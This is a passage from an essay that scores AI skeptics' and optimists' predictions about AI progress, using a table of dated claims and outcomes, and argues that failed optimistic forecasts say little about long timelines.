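The table lists skeptical claims by date. It includes two people, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubted short timelines without necessarily sharing the skeptics' view of scaling. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they bet against a claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

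| Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | 2022 | None | Wrong by 2023 |
| Marcus: pure scaling will eventually run out | 2022 | None | Impossible to score |
| Vitor: image models can't fix their mistakes with relations without something close to AGI | 2022 | June 2025 | Lost the bet |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: the case for very short timelines is overstated | 2022 | Set in the bet | Both conceded in 2023 |
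| Wadhwa and Marcus: AI won't do three of five tasks | 2022 | 2029 | Open |
| Taylor: an easy word puzzle will still defeat models | 2023 | 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus: no massive advance and no impressive GPT-5 | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Right about GPT-5, probably wrong about the advance |
| Chollet: a language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | June 2024 | June 2025 | Wrong after six months |
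| Chollet: o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | December 2024 | Test's release | Right |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus: no system will do more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus and Brundage: Marcus bets that AI won't do eight of the ten | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| LeCun: language models can't invent solutions to new problems | March 2025 | None | Wrong by late 2026 |
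| Marcus: compositional failures will still be easy to find | July 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |

Skeptics did well when they predicted that AI would still fall short of something broad a year later, but badly when they named a particular thing that language models couldn't do or would be slow to learn. Chollet's forecast for o3 is the main exception, though later models scored above 90% on that test too. The list isn't a random sample, since people remember striking mistakes better than dull successes, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that individual failures tend not to last.

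Optimists have a poor record too, mostly because they expected broad effects too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 4, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within months, Musk's for the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

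Several of these predictions would also fail the standard applied to the skeptics. Musk didn't say how to tell whether AI is smarter than any single person. Taylor marked his prediction "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. She marked Amodei's forecast false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor way to measure who does the programming. Other optimists were more precise. One user predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025, and the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline.

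These misses are a fair reason to distrust the most confident optimists, but they are much weaker evidence for a long timeline. Musk's forecast for 2025 would almost certainly have failed whether general intelligence arrives in 2030 or in 2060, so its failure gives hardly any reason to prefer the later date.
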